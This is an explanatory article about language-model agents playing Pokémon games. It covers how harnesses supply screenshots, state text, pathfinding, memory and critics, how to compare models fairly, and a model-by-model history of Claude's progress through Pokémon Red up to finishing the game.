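# AI agents that finish classic video games: cost, time, and what Claude's progress at Pokémon shows

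## How a language model plays a video game

Since February 2025, AI companies and hobbyists have been using language models to play long video games from start to finish, usually Pokémon games and usually on a livestream. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, which now also accept images. They still reply in text, but a games console responds only to buttons, so other software, called the harness, shows the game to the model and turns its replies into button presses. A model that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result is called an agent.

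### The loop

David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind the first of the well-known Pokémon streams, has published a simplified version of his code, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, which describes the whole cycle in five lines. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the old console on an ordinary computer. The harness takes a screenshot from the emulator, reads some facts about the state of the game from its memory, and sends both to Claude. Claude replies with an explanation and a command. The harness carries out the command, and the cycle starts over. Each cycle is called a step.

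The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes in detail how Claude Fable 5 played Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, in July 2026. At each step, the model receives the current screenshot and the text of its own notes, followed by a fixed line asking what it will do next. It reasons briefly in writing, then calls one of two tools, which are commands it issues by writing them in an agreed format. One tool presses a list of buttons and the other overwrites the notes. The instructions recommend one to five presses at a time. Fable 5 averaged 3.3, most often pressing A five times to get through a conversation or "up" five times to walk along a corridor. The harness then waits for the picture to stop changing and takes the next screenshot.

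Early in that run, a ledge blocked the character from going north. Fable 5 saw in the next screenshot that the character hadn't moved, tried other spots along the ledge until it found a gap, and wrote in its notes that ledges can only be crossed downwards. It had no more trouble with ledges after that. These agents mostly work this way, making a small guess and checking it against the next screenshot.

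The agent perceives nothing between still images of the game. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* explains that Claude cannot watch the character walk or hear the bump when he hits a tree. It has to work out from the next image what its last few button presses did.

Models read and write in tokens, units that are often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Images also become tokens, a couple of hundred per screenshot in the blogger's setup. Providers charge by the token, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the harness has to resend whatever the model should know about the game so far. That history has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and a long game soon exceeds it. In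 the blogger's logs, a typical step added about 1,070 tokens to the history. Two thousand steps, which took Fable 5 only a little way past the first of the game's eight badges, would come to roughly two million tokens. At the same pace, a complete playthrough, meaning one run of a game from a new save towards its ending, would reach tens of millions, more than any context window holds.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model periodically replaces the full record with a summary of recent events. The blogger's harness did this every 20 steps and discarded the old screenshots. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), by the developer of the best-known Gemini stream, gives an interval of roughly 100 actions. Compaction keeps the run going, but the model loses anything left out of the summary and the notes, and errors in them tend to persist. In one of the blogger's earlier tests, a small model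 wrote a note that all movement directions fail. It then acted on the note rather than the live screen for more than 1,800 steps, until the blogger gave up on the run.

### Pokémon Red as a task

Pokémon Red came out on Nintendo's Game Boy in 1996. The player steers a boy, seen from above, through towns, routes and caves laid out on a grid, catches creatures called Pokémon, and uses them to fight other trainers' Pokémon. To finish the story, he must win eight badges by beating eight gym leaders, then defeat four strong trainers in a row, called the Elite Four, and finally the Champion, his childhood rival.

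*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) lists the sequence of tasks that begins the game: choose a first Pokémon from Professor Oak, fetch a parcel from the next town, carry it back, cross a forest, beat the first gym leader, get through a maze-like cave called Mt. Moon, beat the second leader, and help a man named Bill, which opens the way to the next city. These tasks make up about a fifth of the game. After that, the player can do many of the remaining tasks in different orders.

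Battles are turn-based. Each Pokémon knows up to four moves, and each move has a type that is strong against some opponents and weak against others. Water moves, for example, do double damage to fire Pokémon. A Pokémon that runs out of hit points faints. If the whole team faints, the player returns to the last Pokémon Center they visited, where they can heal and try again. A bad decision wastes time, sometimes a lot of it, but an agent can keep making mistakes for weeks without ending the run.

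Language models have mostly got stuck in the places between fights rather than in the fights themselves. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists most of these places. Team Rocket's hideout has floor arrows whose directions the player needs to read. The Silph Co. office tower has a key card on one of its many floors. The mansion on Cinnabar Island has switches that change which barriers are open. In Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. The Safari Zone removes the player after a limited number of steps.

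A child usually needs 20 to 40 hours for all this. Game Rant, citing the website HowLongToBeat, gives 26 hours for the main story. *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a running set of notes on LessWrong, also uses 26 hours for Red, and 30 for FireRed.

### Why anyone would test a model this way

Most tests of language models consist of short questions with known answers, but Hershey told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude handles work "over a very long period of time". Dianne Na Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, similarly told The Information that how a model does on a long task with a goal "is not something you can know from multiple-choice questions".

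Pokémon is a long game. Pleines and colleagues found that human players needed about 11,000 button presses on average just to reach Cerulean City, where the second gym is. A language model can make several presses in one step, so it takes fewer steps to cover the same distance. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, or standardised test, based on the opening of a later game, Pokémon Emerald. Average human players reached and beat the first gym there in 1 hour and 22 minutes. A language-model agent needs thousands of steps and millions of tokens of reasoning to do the same.

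The decisions also depend on one another, which matters more than their number. Bill's errand consists of three simple interactions inside one house, but the player must do them in the right order, and leaving halfway resets the sequence. One of Claude's more promising early runs ended because Claude never recognised that it had to talk to Bill. That mistake blocked all later progress, whereas on a quiz it would have been one wrong answer out of many.

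Milestones are fixed points of progress, such as earning a badge or reaching a new city. They let researchers rank models even when none finishes the game. When Anthropic first published results, in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), no version of Claude had come close to finishing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earned three badges, while Claude 3.0 Sonnet had never left the house where the story begins.

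It also helps that a battle menu stays open for as long as the player likes, so a model that deliberates for a minute before each move faces the same fight as one that answers in a second. Karten and colleagues also ran a contest in competitive Pokémon battles, where the normal rules allow 60 to 90 seconds a turn. They found that too short for language models and had to add a mode with nearly unlimited time. The single-player game needs no such change, and the blogger's emulator ran in real time throughout, without pausing for the model to think.

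Two things make the test's results hard to interpret. The first is that Game Boy graphics are coarse, and a model that cannot tell a door from a wall will fail however well it plans. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, puts this problem first in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, saying that a language model has to work out what the pixels mean before it can play at all. The second is that models have read the many Pokémon walkthroughs on the internet. In early 2025, Claude already knew the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them.

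### How the streams began

Hershey, who worked on the team that helps Anthropic's customers build agents, started the project on the side around June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. He was partly inspired by Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 event in which more than a million people on the streaming site Twitch steered one game of Pokémon Red by typing commands into a chat. At first, leaving the house and finding Professor Oak was notable progress for Claude. Hershey tried again with each major model and posted updates to colleagues, and following along became a pastime at Anthropic. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he told Engadget, "you could squint and see signs of life", and in February 2025 Anthropic put the game on a public Twitch stream.

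Within weeks, others began copying Claude's Pokémon stream. Joel Z, an engineer with no connection to Google, started a Gemini stream after seeing Claude's, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, in May 2025. OpenAI's o3 and then GPT-5 finished Red on their own streams. Claude, whose stream came first, did not finish the game until May 2026, with Opus 4.7. The following month, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only screenshots.

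These agents differ from the systems that became famous for beating people at Go or StarCraft, which each learned a single game by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system plays over and over, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Pleines and colleagues trained such a system on Pokémon Red, rewarding it for story events and for each new square it visited. The result is a tiny network that can play only this game. Hershey's Claude was a general-purpose model with no special training for Pokémon, the same one that Anthropic's customers used to write code.

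That is why people read more into these runs than they would into a high score. Two questions remain open, which are how much money and time it takes to finish a game and what finishing shows about the model. The blogger paid $65.40 to get Fable 5 to the first badge, and published completion times run from about 50 hours to more than 800. Different harnesses give different amounts of help, so two completions may not be the same achievement. Reaching a milestone also doesn't show how well an agent played. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a benchmark from October, three leading models all won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, but the quickest took about four times as many frames of game time as the human record and the slowest nearly twelve times as many.

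## The harness: what the surrounding software does for the model

By April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far through Pokémon as Claude, in about 68,000 actions against Claude's 215,000. Some Google employees promoted this as a win for Gemini. Julian Bradshaw, who had been watching both streams, argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) that nobody could tell which model was better, because they were using different harnesses. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, the developer of the Gemini stream also asks readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, since the two models have different tools and receive different information. He thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

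Karten and colleagues divide these systems into five parts: state representation, tools, memory, feedback and fine-tuning. The first four are software around the model, and each compensates for something the model does badly. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training on the task.

*Research Notes*, written anonymously in April 2025, gives the most detailed account of what each part of the harness does. Its author ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red in nearly the same harness, adding features as the models got stuck. The tests were informal, and newer models see the screen much better, but the tests still show which features helped and which the models ignored.

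### State representation

The simplest harness sends the model only a screenshot. Most also send state text, which lists facts that a program reads from the game's memory, such as the character's position, the current map and each Pokémon's hit points. The emulator stores these as numbers, and the program writes them out in words. The model then has exact information about things it might have misread on the screen.

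Early models often misread the screen. According to Google's report on Gemini 2.5, quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), the model "struggled to utilize the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen directly", despite excellent results on tests with real-world images. The harness therefore put text from the game's memory into the model's context. With that text and its tools, Gemini didn't need to see the screen. The streams have also used modified versions of Pokémon Red and Blue that add colour.

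Some harnesses also add markings to the screenshot. The Claude stream marked walkable squares in cyan and blocked ones in red. *Research Notes* started without these markings but eventually found them necessary, because the models kept trying to walk through tables and walls. Even with the markings, Claude and Gemini sometimes mistook open ground for a building and walked up and down looking for its door.

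The current location's name, though a short piece of the state text, mattered more than it might seem. Without it, the models made up a location and acted on it, and one speculated that it had teleported four cities away. Even when they were given the name, they often argued that it must be wrong, and stopped only when the instructions sternly warned them that it came straight from the game's memory and they had to trust it.

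Developers choose how much game information the harness gives the model. In the benchmark by Karten and colleagues, the agent gets the species, levels and hit points of its team, but no information about items, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles, so it still has to look at the screen for those. Nunu AI's system gives its model the map, team, items and other characters as text.

### Tools

Every harness has a tool for pressing buttons. Most of the other tools help the character get from place to place, which the models of early 2025 did very badly. According to *Research Notes*, all three models were hopeless at any route more complicated than a straight line, even with numbered squares and detailed instructions.

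Programmers usually solve this with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the shortest route across a grid. It builds routes one square at a time from the starting point. For each square it reaches, it adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it always continues from the square with the lowest total. The estimate can be the horizontal distance to the target plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A computer does this almost instantly, and the route is correct if the map is accurate.

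It matters a lot where that map comes from. Two teams in the contest that Karten and colleagues ran used A*. Anthonys took the walkable squares from the game's memory, while Deepest let its program use only squares the agent had already seen, so its agent still had to explore.

The first Claude and Gemini harnesses differed in a similar way. Claude could pick a square on the screen and the harness would walk the character there, but Claude had to work out how to get around a wall that ran off the edge of the screen. Gemini's pathfinder could take the character to a square halfway across the map, as long as the route stayed on explored ground. Gemini could probably recross a maze in one or two turns, while the same maze would take Claude all day.

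This pathfinder was a second copy of Gemini rather than a conventional program. It had instructions to work through a breadth-first search in its written reasoning, checking every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. The developer added it mid-run, on April 14, 2025, and Gemini then solved a maze in Team Rocket's hideout. The news site The Decoder describes another copy of Gemini, the "Boulder Puzzle Strategist", which handled the puzzles where the player pushes rocks. The main Gemini decided when to use either one.

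A model may also ignore a tool. In the *Research Notes* tests, Claude rarely used the navigation tool at first, and used it badly when it did, because it didn't know which square was which. Printing coordinates on the screenshot helped, but Claude still used the tool only occasionally.

### Memory

Every harness has to make up for the model's lack of memory between replies. Besides compaction, the Claude stream used note files, the Gemini stream a notepad and map markers, and the GPT stream a notepad and a list of goals.

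*Research Notes* describes a simple version of this. The model could permanently label a square, for example to record a door and where it led, and the harness then showed the label in the text and on the screenshot. The models stopped getting lost on the way back to a Pokémon Center they had already seen. But they needed a lot of coaching to use the labels, and an occasional wrong label could distract a model for hundreds of actions.

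Deciding what to write down was difficult for the models because they had little sense of how long anything had taken. They could spend a long time on a puzzle and then not record the solution because they didn't recognise that the puzzle had been hard.

Remembering more can even hurt an agent. o3 was the best of the three at keeping track of its history, but it once got the position of the starting Pokémon wrong by a couple of squares. It then spent hundreds of actions in Professor Oak's laboratory trying to pick one up where the screen plainly showed nothing. Claude made such mistakes too, but was more likely to notice that its earlier claims were nonsense. Similarly, when Karten and colleagues gave their agent access to Pokémon wikis, it sometimes played worse because it found contradictory information or followed advice for a different version of the game, so they left the wikis out.

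### Feedback

In the basic loop, which researchers call ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), the only feedback is the next screenshot. The loop works well if the model detects when something has gone wrong, which early models often failed to do.

The usual addition is a critic. In the *Research Notes* harness, this was a second call to the same model, with its own instructions, at each compaction. The critic checked the recent history for common signs that the model was stuck and suggested something else to try. It occasionally repeated a hallucination from the history as fact, but it helped more than it hurt.

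Karten and colleagues divide the job further in their harness, PokéAgent. One agent works out why the main agent is stuck by comparing its situation with reliable map data. Another checks whether the main agent has reached its current goal, since it sometimes treats a goal as finished when it isn't.

The PokéAgent paper presents self-evaluation as the main difference between its system and the public streams, which it describes as having no explicit way for a model to evaluate its own decisions. That seems too strong, because *Research Notes* reports that the Claude and Gemini streams both already had critics, an idea its author was bringing back.

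### Fine-tuning

Karten and colleagues list all the streams, and their own system, as "zero-shot", meaning the model had no training on the task. But Claude helped build its own harness. Hershey told Engadget that he delegated much of the programming to Anthropic's coding agent, including the overlay that helps Claude make sense of the game world.

Heatz, the team that won the contest's race to the first gym badge in Pokémon Emerald, used a language model to split the route into small goals. For each goal, the model wrote a program to reach it and a test of whether the program had succeeded. When a program failed, the model read the logs and revised the code. Heatz then trained neural networks to imitate the working programs and improved them with reinforcement learning. The networks ran faster than the programs and found savings that nobody had programmed, such as shorter routes and trainers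 they didn't need to fight. In the end these networks played the game, so the win is evidence about a system that a language model helped build, not about how well a language model plays.

### The main harnesses and how they changed

| Harness | State | Tools | Memory | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude stream | Screenshot, location, team, marked walkable tiles | Walk to a square on screen; zoom added for Opus 4.7 | Summaries and note files; stored screenshots added for Opus 4.7 | Critic, later removed |
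| Gemini stream | Screenshot, object positions; tile data and text minimap, both later removed | Pathfinder and boulder-puzzle agents, later removed; code the model writes itself | Summaries, notepad, map markers | Critic in the first run |
| GPT stream | Screenshot, location, team, money, tile colours | Buttons, minimap built by the model | Notepad, goal tracker | Varied |
| PokéAgent | Screenshot, map, team, bag | A* pathfinding, buttons | Summaries, searchable store of discoveries | Separate agents for reflection and checking |
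| Vision-only replication with Fable 5 | Screenshot | Buttons | Summaries, one set of notes | Next screenshot |
| Jev | Text from the game's memory | A* pathfinding | Guide that sets the next goal | Developer, with help from Claude Opus 5 |

The Claude harness now helps the model less in some ways and more in others. Hershey removed the critic, the hints on how to interpret the graphics and most of the general advice in the instructions. He also relaxed limits on note files and button presses that were meant to prevent mistakes. For Opus 4.7, the model that finished the game, he added two tools. One enlarges part of the screen, which adds no information but helps models notice details. The other stores screenshots for later reference.

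It's hard to say how much these two tools contributed. Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches in Victory Road without zooming in, but had to zoom in to read the floor arrows in Team Rocket's hideout. The stored screenshots helped it at least once. It had walked past a Pokémon Center because it thought the blue roof meant a shop, and later used a saved screenshot to work out which building was which. Opus 4.7 could also press A several times in one step during conversations and menus, which saved steps when running away from wild Pokémon. It's unknown how earlier Claude models would have done with the same changes.

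The first Gemini harness gave much more help. Its instructions included details such as using Surf, the move for crossing water, when a long route has water in the middle. The developer kept changing the harness during the run. On his page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he says that these changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and that he gave no walkthroughs or direct instructions for places like Mt. Moon. Bradshaw does report one direct instruction, to stay on a certain floor of Team Rocket's hideout and solve the maze there, but Gemini left the floor anyway.

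After criticism of this help, the developer removed much of it. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue without the minimap, the tile data or the ready-made agents for pathfinding and boulder puzzles. It could still write Python programs to find routes, but it had to work out the method itself.

A vision-only harness gives the model only screenshots and general aids such as notes. In *The Strongest Model Yet Beat Pokémon With Vision Alone*, 김이더 writes that the harness for Anthropic's FireRed run had no maps, navigation aids or game-state feed, and that older Claude models had struggled even with plenty of helper tools.

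### The Jev run

In September 2026, Christian Mathiesen, a developer at the software company Frigade, finished Pokémon Red using a model that can't write text. The model is Jev, made by the company TypeSafe. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) explains that Jev is a decision model. A developer sends it a description of a situation and some questions, and it answers each one with a choice or a score, along with probabilities. According to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic.

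The playthrough lasted 37 hours and 40 minutes and cost $1.65 for 16,150 decisions, or about a hundredth of a cent per decision. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so Jev received about 2,400 tokens, or several pages of text, before each choice. It usually answers in a tenth of a second to half a second, so its responses probably took between half an hour and a little over two hours in total. The game and the surrounding program took up the rest of the time.

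That program handled most of what makes Pokémon hard for a language model, leaving Jev to pick from a list of options. It read the game's memory, so Jev never had to interpret a picture. A* computed the routes. A guide set the goals, so Jev didn't have to plan the journey or remember the purpose of each trip. Mathiesen acknowledges in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide", though the line leads into an advertisement for Frigade's product, which guides users through apps. When the run reached a dead end, Claude Opus 5 helped Mathiesen get past it.

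Jev also played without most of this help, choosing the raw buttons itself, and didn't leave the first town. The model and game were the same, so the change of harness made the difference between finishing the game and barely starting it. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) contrasts Jev's success in under a week with chatbots that "stalled for months". But those chatbots had to navigate for themselves, and some got stuck on things that Jev's program handled.

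The run does show that a very cheap model can make the remaining choices well enough. It is less clear how good those choices were. One way to find out is to have the program pick at random from the same lists. A player who loses a battle loses time and half their money but can keep playing, so even a program choosing at random might get far.

### How much help is too much?

Bradshaw thinks Pokémon is a good test of language models only if they play mostly on their own, without specialised tools. With too much help, he argues, "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". A small neural network trained by reinforcement learning had already finished Pokémon Red, so we learn little just from seeing a computer do it. It is more interesting to see how well a model does at something it was never trained for.

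Some readers on LessWrong disagreed. One called it gatekeeping to withhold credit from a model that had got so far with a fairly light harness. Another argued that what a model can do alone hardly matters, because in real work it will have human help and the best harness people can build. Someone replied that people get very little help in law school entrance exams and driving tests, even though lawyers have colleagues. The answer was that testing an agent without its harness is more like testing a person with parts of their brain switched off.

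That comparison is convincing for memory, because any agent on a long job needs notes and summaries, and the same kind of notes would be useful for writing software. It's much less convincing for a boulder-puzzle agent, which can only solve boulder puzzles. One commenter suggested that advice is general enough if it would help with several different games. Notes, compaction, the zoom tool and a critic with general instructions easily pass that test. A text map taken from the game's memory and a guide to Pokémon Red don't. Pathfinding code passes if the model wrote it itself.

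By this rule, Bradshaw is mostly right about the early streams, although his critics are right that it isn't sensible to test a model without any memory. Runs with a lot of specialised help are still useful, because companies do build special tools for particular jobs, and these runs show what a model can do after an engineer has spent weeks adapting the job to it.

### What a fair comparison would need

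To compare two models fairly, the developer would give both the same version of the game, state text, tools, general instructions, and limits on notes and on button presses per step. The developer would also have to finalize the harness before the run and not change it during the run.

Karten and colleagues note that the public streams pause the game while the model thinks, so a slow model loses nothing inside the game. Their own benchmark keeps the game running during that time, which puts slow models at a disadvantage.

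*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a nearly fair test. The developer of the Gemini stream raced the two models in the same game, using the same Gemini Plays Pokemon harness.

But even an identical harness can suit one model better than another. In the *Research Notes* tests, Claude had no trouble with state text split into about seven pieces. Gemini reliably noticed the screenshot only when all the text came first, in one block. o3 often overlooked information in its tool results, so the author had to send it in a separate message. It therefore makes more sense to give each model the same information but let the format vary. Under roughly these conditions, the author wasn't convinced that Gemini 2.5 Pro was meaningfully better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite Gemini's lead on the streams.

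Results from one harness may also not carry over to others. Karten and colleagues therefore propose testing every model in every harness to show how much of a result depends on the model and how much on the harness. In their own comparison, the same models that succeeded with PokéAgent lost track of the game in general coding harnesses.

Luck makes rigorous testing slow because results vary from run to run. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed, and Claude's time to get through Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts. Bradshaw estimated in 2025 that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models.

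## Claude's attempts at Pokémon, from 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5

The record of Claude's progress consists mostly of one long run per model, in a harness that Hershey kept changing, so small differences between two models don't mean much. But the overall change is large. In June 2024, Claude couldn't get out of the first town, and in May 2026 it finished the game.

Anthropic's model names combine a class with a version number. Sonnet is the mid-sized class, Opus is larger, and Fable 5 belongs to a newer class above Opus. The runs below are of Pokémon Red unless the table gives another game. A dash in the steps column means there is no reliable figure.

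| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 Sonnet | First house | – | Leaving the house |
| 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Pallet Town, the first town | – | Stuck in a corner |
| 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Viridian Forest | – | Stalled in the forest |
| 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's test | Third badge | About 35,000 | None reported |
| 3.7 Sonnet, public stream | Third badge | Over 200,000 | Never reached Rock Tunnel |
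| Opus 4 | Celadon City, three badges | 52,279 by Lavender Town, the town before | Team Rocket's hideout and the fourth gym |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No further in the story | – | The same two places |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road, eight badges | About 230,000 | Boulder switches |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, eight badges | About 30,000 to get there | Boulder switches |
| Opus 4.7 | Finished the game | – | None |
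| Fable 5, FireRed, Anthropic's run | Finished the game | – | None |
| Fable 5, FireRed, independent run | First badge, then Route 3 | 2,000 | Step limit |
| Fable 5, Sapphire | First badge, then the second gym leader | 2,000 | Step limit |
| Fable 5, Crystal | Route 29, the first road | 763 | Getting past the ledges |
| Fable 5, Team Rocket Edition | Prologue | 2,000 | Step limit |

### Before the stream

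Hershey's first attempts, with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went badly. According to Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?*, Claude kept trying to run from battles it couldn't escape, and after getting stuck in a corner it wrote a letter formally requesting a reset.

The older Claude 3.0 Sonnet failed to leave the first house, but the exit can be hard to find. It is a mat with no visible door, and the player has to stand on it and press down. One LessWrong reader remembered getting stuck there at age eight or nine, and the makers of FireRed changed the mat so that it sticks out a bit.

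In October 2024, an updated 3.5 Sonnet beat the rival and got past Pallet Town for the first time. It then stalled in Viridian Forest, the game's first maze, according to a blog post by the headset maker VIVE.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet won its three badges in about 35,000 steps in Anthropic's own test. On the public stream, it needed nearly twice as many. Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a prediction market page where viewers bet play money on Claude's progress, lists the third badge at around step 61,000. The run went on past 200,000 steps without a fourth. The difference between the test and the stream gives some idea of how much luck matters, although the two harnesses may also have differed.

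Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few floors, took Claude days to cross. In the run in which it won three badges, Claude reached Pewter City, the last town before the cave, by about step 5,500 and came out on the far side of the cave at step 21,496. In an earlier public run, it took 78 hours to get through.

Claude had trouble getting past Mt. Moon partly because the road is called Route 4 on both sides of it. Claude knew that it had to take Route 4 to get to Cerulean City, so from the near side it concluded that it could walk there without going through the cave. Whenever it wandered into the cave anyway, it deliberately let its whole team faint so that the game would send it back to the entrance, even when it was a good part of the way through. Viewers named this the blackout strategy. It ended when the critic, the second copy of Claude that looked for loops, noticed the problem and told Claude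 to go through Mt. Moon.

Claude's notes often made things worse. One public run ended because the notes had filled up with false claims about Claude's progress and next destination, and Claude kept exploring the southern wall of Cerulean City. True notes didn't always help. Claude would write that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no way through a barrier, then try the same barrier the next time it came up.

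It also preferred places that came up often in its notes, though an explorer should favor those that come up rarely. Once, after finding a ladder it had rarely reached, it went straight back to one it had seen hundreds of times to check whether that one led anywhere. A language model continues the text it receives, so a place mentioned often in its notes is probably more likely to appear in its next plan.

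Claude also didn't get bored. A child who had walked around the same cave for an hour would get fed up and try something random, which is sometimes what's needed.

### Three badges again

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the announcement, the company praised the model's use of memory files while playing Pokémon, including a "Navigation Guide" it had written for itself. But Opus 4 still had only three badges. Hershey told viewers that it was much better at keeping track of things. As a result, he said, it would notice when it had spent 100 steps on one problem and get upset, and he had to reassure it that nothing was wrong.

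The public run shows how a small mistake by the harness could slow Claude down. To get into the third gym, Claude needed a Pokémon that could learn Cut, the move that removes small trees, and none of its team could. Claude was battling a wild Oddish, which can learn Cut, when the critic told it that Oddish can't and recommended a Farfetch'd instead. Claude could get a Farfetch'd only by catching a Spearow and trading it, which it eventually did.

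Opus 4 then entered Rock Tunnel at about step 38,000, further than any previous Claude had got. The tunnel took it more than 50 hours. It reached Lavender Town, on the other side, at step 52,279 and went on to Celadon City. Hershey reset the game in August 2025. Opus 4 had got two towns further than 3.7 Sonnet in about a quarter of the steps, but it had won no more badges, and many viewers described the run as no progress.

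Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 reached the same part of the game faster but got no further. Claude could not get through Team Rocket's hideout or find the way into Erika's gym in Celadon.

### Opus 4.5: three ways to get stuck

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got past both. It reliably recognised doors, shops and Pokémon Centers, could repeat a trip it had written down properly, and noticed sooner when it was going in circles. It finished Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps.

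Opus 4.5's remaining failures were stranger. A small tree blocks the way to Erika's gym, and Claude has to cut it down. Opus 4.5 knew that Cut had something to do with getting in, but it was looking for an open path and walked past the tree, which was on the screen. It spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling the building, and sometimes tried to use Cut on the roof. Eventually it gave up and went to Team Rocket's hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

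It had spent about 9,000 of those steps at one spot in the hideout, where arrows on the floor carry the player across the room. The only way forward was over two arrows to Claude's left, but Claude knew the lift it wanted was somewhere to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. Nearby, it mistook a plain grey wall for the lift. Hershey had already made the hideout easier by having the harness label the arrows as obstructions and wait for the character to stop spinning before taking the next screenshot.

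Opus 4.5 recognised the same arrows and trees at other times, so poor image recognition can't fully explain these mistakes. It misread the screen most often when it was close to a target and working from a firm assumption about where the target should be. A viewer who documented these episodes suspected that the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the output, was filtering out whatever didn't fit the current plan. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but nobody has examined the model's internals to check it.

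Opus 4.5 next got stuck in the Silph Co. tower, where the player needs a Card Key that lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of one storey. Unlike the other Claude models, it wrongly treated items on the ground as worthless. It often failed to see them, even though the harness added a small text label, and when it did see the key, it tended to dismiss it as an irrelevant character. It went from floor to floor for weeks before picking up the key on one of its many trips, for no reason that viewers could identify. Silph Co. took just over 50,000 steps, compared with about 29,000 for the whole game up to that point.

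The Safari Zone, which viewers had expected to be the worst place, took only about 8,000 steps. Claude could write down which parts of the park it had searched and go somewhere else on its next visit. But it overlooked the Gold Teeth, which the park's warden exchanges for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. When it realised much later that it needed Strength, it got back there quickly by following its notes.

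The mansion on Cinnabar Island was much harder because its switches change the layout. A note that a corridor is blocked is true only until someone presses a switch, and may then mislead Claude. Claude therefore had to record which barriers went with which switch setting. Opus 4.5 never made that connection. It kept writing down wrong conclusions and took 112,000 steps to find the Secret Key that opens the island's gym.

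By late January 2026, Opus 4.5 had eight badges and was stuck in Victory Road at about 230,000 steps. Viewers had given up on the run more than once and called for Hershey to step in, but Claude kept going until it found the solution by chance. A person with the same weaknesses would have quit long before. It therefore makes sense to give Opus 4.5 more credit for the Safari Zone, where its method worked, than for the mansion.

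### What Claude wrote down

Opus 4.6 started over in February 2026 and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Better notes were probably one of the main reasons. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the memory files of Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4.6 after 14,000 steps each.

Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had 31 memory files. It had written down what characters told it, whether or not it mattered. Two files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. In one of them, it wrote that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars, that only Weedle has poison, and that this was crucial for future battles.

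Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, organised into folders. One file contained lessons from its failures. Claude had written that it should knock out Bellsprout quickly, before Bellsprout could put its team to sleep, and throw away spare items before entering a dungeon, because the bag holds only 20. It had also noted that it should try every starting square in mazes with spinning floors, since different squares lead to different places, a lesson that would have helped Opus 4.5 in Team Rocket's hideout.

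Another entry recorded that a wall was solid along its whole length and gave the wall's coordinates and the step number. 3.7 Sonnet had written similar notes about walls, but a note with coordinates is much easier to apply when the wall comes back into view.

The number of files matters less than their content because it depends partly on the harness. Opus 4 had only one file on the stream. Anthropic also chose which notes to show, but another test in the same article supports the same conclusion. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, Anthropic let several models summarise their own history as they worked. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. Some of that gain may just come from better searching. Sonnet 4.5 was also the last Claude model to get stuck in Celadon City, and Opus 4.5 was the first to get through.

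### The boulder switches

Opus 4.6 then spent months on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, where each floor switch is a small circle on one tile. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles have more possible positions, so the same method takes much longer, and after a while the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

People who watched the run disagree about what went wrong. The viewer who wrote it up thought that Opus 4.6, like Opus 4.5, couldn't see the switch. Opus 4.7, with better vision, saw the switches and finished the game, which seems to support that explanation.

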